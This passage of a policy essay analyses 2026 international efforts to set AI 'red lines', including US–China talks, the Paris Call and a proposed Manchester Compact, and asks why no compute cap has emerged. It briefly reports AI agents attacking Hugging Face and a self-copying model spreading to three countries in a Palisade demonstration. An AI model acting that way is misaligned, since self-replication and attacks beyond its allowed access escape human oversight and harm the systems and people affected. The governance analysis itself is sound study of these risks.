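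Amodei and Altman wanted more. *The U.S. and China are quietly talking AI guardrails* (Roytburg, 2026) reports that Amodei suggested to the Security Council on 23 September that countries start with small agreements they could all accept, such as a ban on using AI to make biological weapons. Governments would then develop ways to verify each other's promises and set up a global alert system. Altman asked for fast, shared reporting of incidents.

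Trump posted the next morning that he and China both wanted to leave the technology "exactly where it is". Hours later, Xi stood beside him at the White House and spoke of keeping AI "always under human control".

At the summit, the US and China agreed to hold a regular dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, with the next exchange due by November, and to set up a channel for reporting incidents. The published terms do not specify a dangerous capability or a numerical limit. Stan (2026), in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*, points out that the White House did not define an incident. It is therefore unclear whether the attack on Hugging Face by OpenAI's agents that summer would have counted as one.

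The two governments also used different names for the technology when they announced the deal. According to the White House, both leaders had agreed to call it "super intelligence". Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree to establish AI dialogue* (2026), the announcement from China's state news agency, uses "artificial intelligence" throughout. The difference does no harm while the two sides are only talking, but lawyers would have to resolve it before drafting a ban on superintelligence.

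Lonergan classes these arrangements as confidence-building measures, voluntary steps that help rivals avoid misreading each other. She argues that they are not arms control, since they restrain neither country and have no enforcement or verification. They could still prepare the way for a limit. The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026) reports Bessent's plan for the two countries to share methods of testing AI. The superpowers lacked shared methods when they chose the 150-kiloton limit on nuclear tests.

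A communication channel is useful only if someone answers. AsiaOne reports that Chinese officials refused American calls after a suspected spy balloon crossed the United States in February 2023. Carla Freeman of Johns Hopkins University thinks Chinese officials won't respond in a crisis until the top leadership has settled on a position, which may take days. By comparison, a self-copying model in Palisade's demonstration reached three more countries in under three hours.

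### A second line, on one side's account

Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said afterwards that they had agreed "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). If so, they have extended the 2024 rule from nuclear weapons to all major military operations.

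The wider rule is also less clear. A nuclear weapon is easy to identify, but the parties could argue over whether a drone attack on an air base is a major operation and whether an officer who switched the drones on that morning was involved. Udinmwen's *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (2026) notes that neither side has explained how the understanding will work. Xinhua's *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (2026) does not mention the understanding, but reports that Xi called for coordination against the safety risks of AI and for keeping AI under human control. Trump warned that regulation could hamper innovation, according to Euronews' *Trump rejects global AI regulation as Xi calls for safety cooperation* (2026).

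### Paris, New York and Manchester

On 9 November 2026, six countries, including France and Canada, and ten companies, including OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, signed the Paris Call for AI Safety and Security. The Next Web's *AI firms sign Macron's Paris Call, but safety group says it lacks teeth* (2026) reports that the signatories promised to share alerts about serious incidents and to allow outside testing "where appropriate". They set no deadlines or common limits on risk. The United States, China, Google and Meta did not sign, so even a strict limit in the Call would not have covered the two leading AI powers.

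On 23 November, Guterres asked countries to develop a global framework within a year for managing AI risks, with independent oversight (Al Jazeera, *UN chief calls for world to agree on AI oversight within a year*, 2026). That timeline ends almost a year after the Global Call's deadline.

A week later the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, called on nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, in an announcement his office titled *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026). Britain will use its presidency of the G20, the group of major economies, to seek a "Manchester Compact" in 2027. It would cover human oversight, the disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Burnham also warned that AI might soon improve itself without human direction. That warning is precise enough to suggest a line, but the compact's four subjects don't include a point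 at which developers must stop. The G20 works by consensus, and Stan reports that the United States has already asked it not to govern AI.

The table sorts these texts by whether they set states a goal (a desired result), a procedure (steps to take) or a line (something they may not do).

| Text | Main content | Kind | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, November 2024 | Humans decide whether to use nuclear weapons | Line | Agreed; no verification |
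| Global Call, September 2025 | Governments should agree on red lines by the end of 2026 | Procedure; its lines are only examples | Campaign appeal; deadline about to pass |
| US–China summit, September 2026 | A dialogue and an incident channel | Procedure | Agreed; "incident" undefined |
| Paris Call, November 2026 | Outside testing and shared alerts | Procedure | Signed by six countries and ten companies |
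| Trump and Xi, November 2026, as Bessent described it | No major military operation without a human | Line, blurred by "major" | Reported by the American side |
| Guterres, November 2026 | A global framework within a year | Procedure | Proposal |
| Manchester Compact, November 2026 | Humans keep control; disclosure and independent checks | Goal and procedures | Proposal for 2027 |

Both lines govern how armed forces use AI. None of the seven texts would stop a training run.

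The phrase "human control" is a focal point of sorts. Biden and Xi used it for nuclear weapons in 2024, the campaigners chose it over "extinction" in 2025, and Xi and Burnham have both used it since. Perhaps governments like it because they can say it without giving anything up. The phrase draws a line only when it is applied to a particular decision, such as launching a missile. Applied to AI as a whole, it may mean different things to different governments. Lonergan notes that China considers AI a risk to the Communist Party's rule as well as to international security, so Chinese officials may partly mean control by the party.

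### No obvious line, or no wish for one

Governments may have agreed on so few bright lines because they don't want a cap. Schelling's theory suggests another explanation, that they may want one but lack a target that stands out enough for each to expect the others to accept it.

In the game with lines A and B, a state that failed to match its rival got nothing. Suppose instead that carrying on without a cap is worth 4 to State 1, while its preferred line is worth only 3. State 1 will then refuse both lines, and making one of them more conspicuous will not change that.

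The best evidence for the first explanation comes from the Global Call. Its organisers had no rival or election to worry about and certainly wanted red lines, but they still couldn't settle on the wording of one. Governments that shared their aim would presumably struggle too.

Governments often settle on arbitrary numbers when they want a deal. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that at the September summit the two countries also extended their trade truce by two months and kept working on tariff cuts for about $30 billion worth of goods. By the White House's account, China agreed to import at least 10 million tonnes of American coal in 2027 and 2028. Coal is an easy case, since customs officers can weigh it and a small shortfall endangers nobody, but the deal shows that these two governments can agree on a number without a natural threshold.

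There is also no known dispute over numbers like the one between Kennedy and Khrushchev over how many inspections to allow. If governments wanted a cap and disagreed only about its level, there should by now be reports of one delegation insisting on 10²⁵ FLOP and another on 10²⁶.

The leaders' public statements point the same way, at least for the United States. ABC News' *Is the world safer from AI risk after the Trump-Xi summit?* (2026) quotes Trump as saying "Whoever wins with AI wins". His administration has settled for a voluntary domestic accord with no stopping point. Sarah Kreps of Cornell University told ABC News that both countries want to avoid a catastrophe, but that the value they place on AI in their rivalry makes bold joint action very difficult.

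China's intentions are harder to judge. Xi keeps asking for cooperation on safety, but his published remarks propose no limit either, and he risks little by asking while Trump refuses. China also wants looser American controls on chips. Roytburg describes a Chinese-led AI organisation of 29 countries, launched in July. Pakistan, one of its founders, told the Security Council that safety measures must not become a way to deny countries technology. Governments that suspect safety measures are meant to do this will see a training cap as a way to keep them behind.

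A government may also want a cap only if its rival complies. Wagman (2026), in *The U.S. and China will never trust each other on AI*, argues that restraint is rational only if each side is confident enough that the other is restrained too. Suppose a cap is worth 3 to a state if both sides comply and −5 if only that state does, and having no cap is worth 0. The state should then sign only if it thinks its rival is at least 62.5 percent likely to comply. At 50 percent the cap is worth −1, so the state rejects it, and outsiders cannot tell it from a state that never wanted a cap. Fearon's account of bargaining predicts the same behaviour when nobody trusts the monitoring.

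Wagman, who once chaired the risk group of the Financial Action Task Force, the international anti-money-laundering body, proposes overcoming this mistrust by negotiating "when to brake". Governments would agree on warning signs, such as rapid growth in the share of AI research that AI does on its own, and on which development steps to slow or pause when those signs appear. They would still have to define "rapid". Most people would call the rise in Claude's share of Anthropic's research between February and August 2026 rapid, so such a pact might already have required a pause, and the US government would have had to be willing to accept it.

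Several kinds of evidence could distinguish the explanations. Records of private talks showing that governments proposed limits and rejected each other's figures would support the first. So would a quick agreement after scientists produced a better measure of danger, if nothing else had changed. If governments adopted a figure that was already available, such as 10²⁵ FLOP, because of a serious accident, the obstacle was probably a lack of will.

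Diplomats could also test whether governments would accept any cap by offering one that would bind nobody for years, such as 10²⁹ FLOP, a hundred times the loosest of the four proposals. A government that refused even this would be objecting either to caps as such or to the inspectors who came with them. To find out which, the parties could first try verification without a limit, as American and Soviet scientists did when they measured each other's nuclear explosions in 1988. A state that wants a cap but distrusts its rival has good reason to join such a trial, while a state that doesn't want a cap has good reason to stay out and call the trial premature.

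On present evidence, the second explanation fits the American government better, and the first describes a difficulty negotiators would face as soon as it changed its position. Trump and Xi are due to meet again in mid-December at the G20 summit in Miami. If either proposed a number there, even one the other rejected, it would be the first public sign that the two governments were bargaining over where to set a cap.
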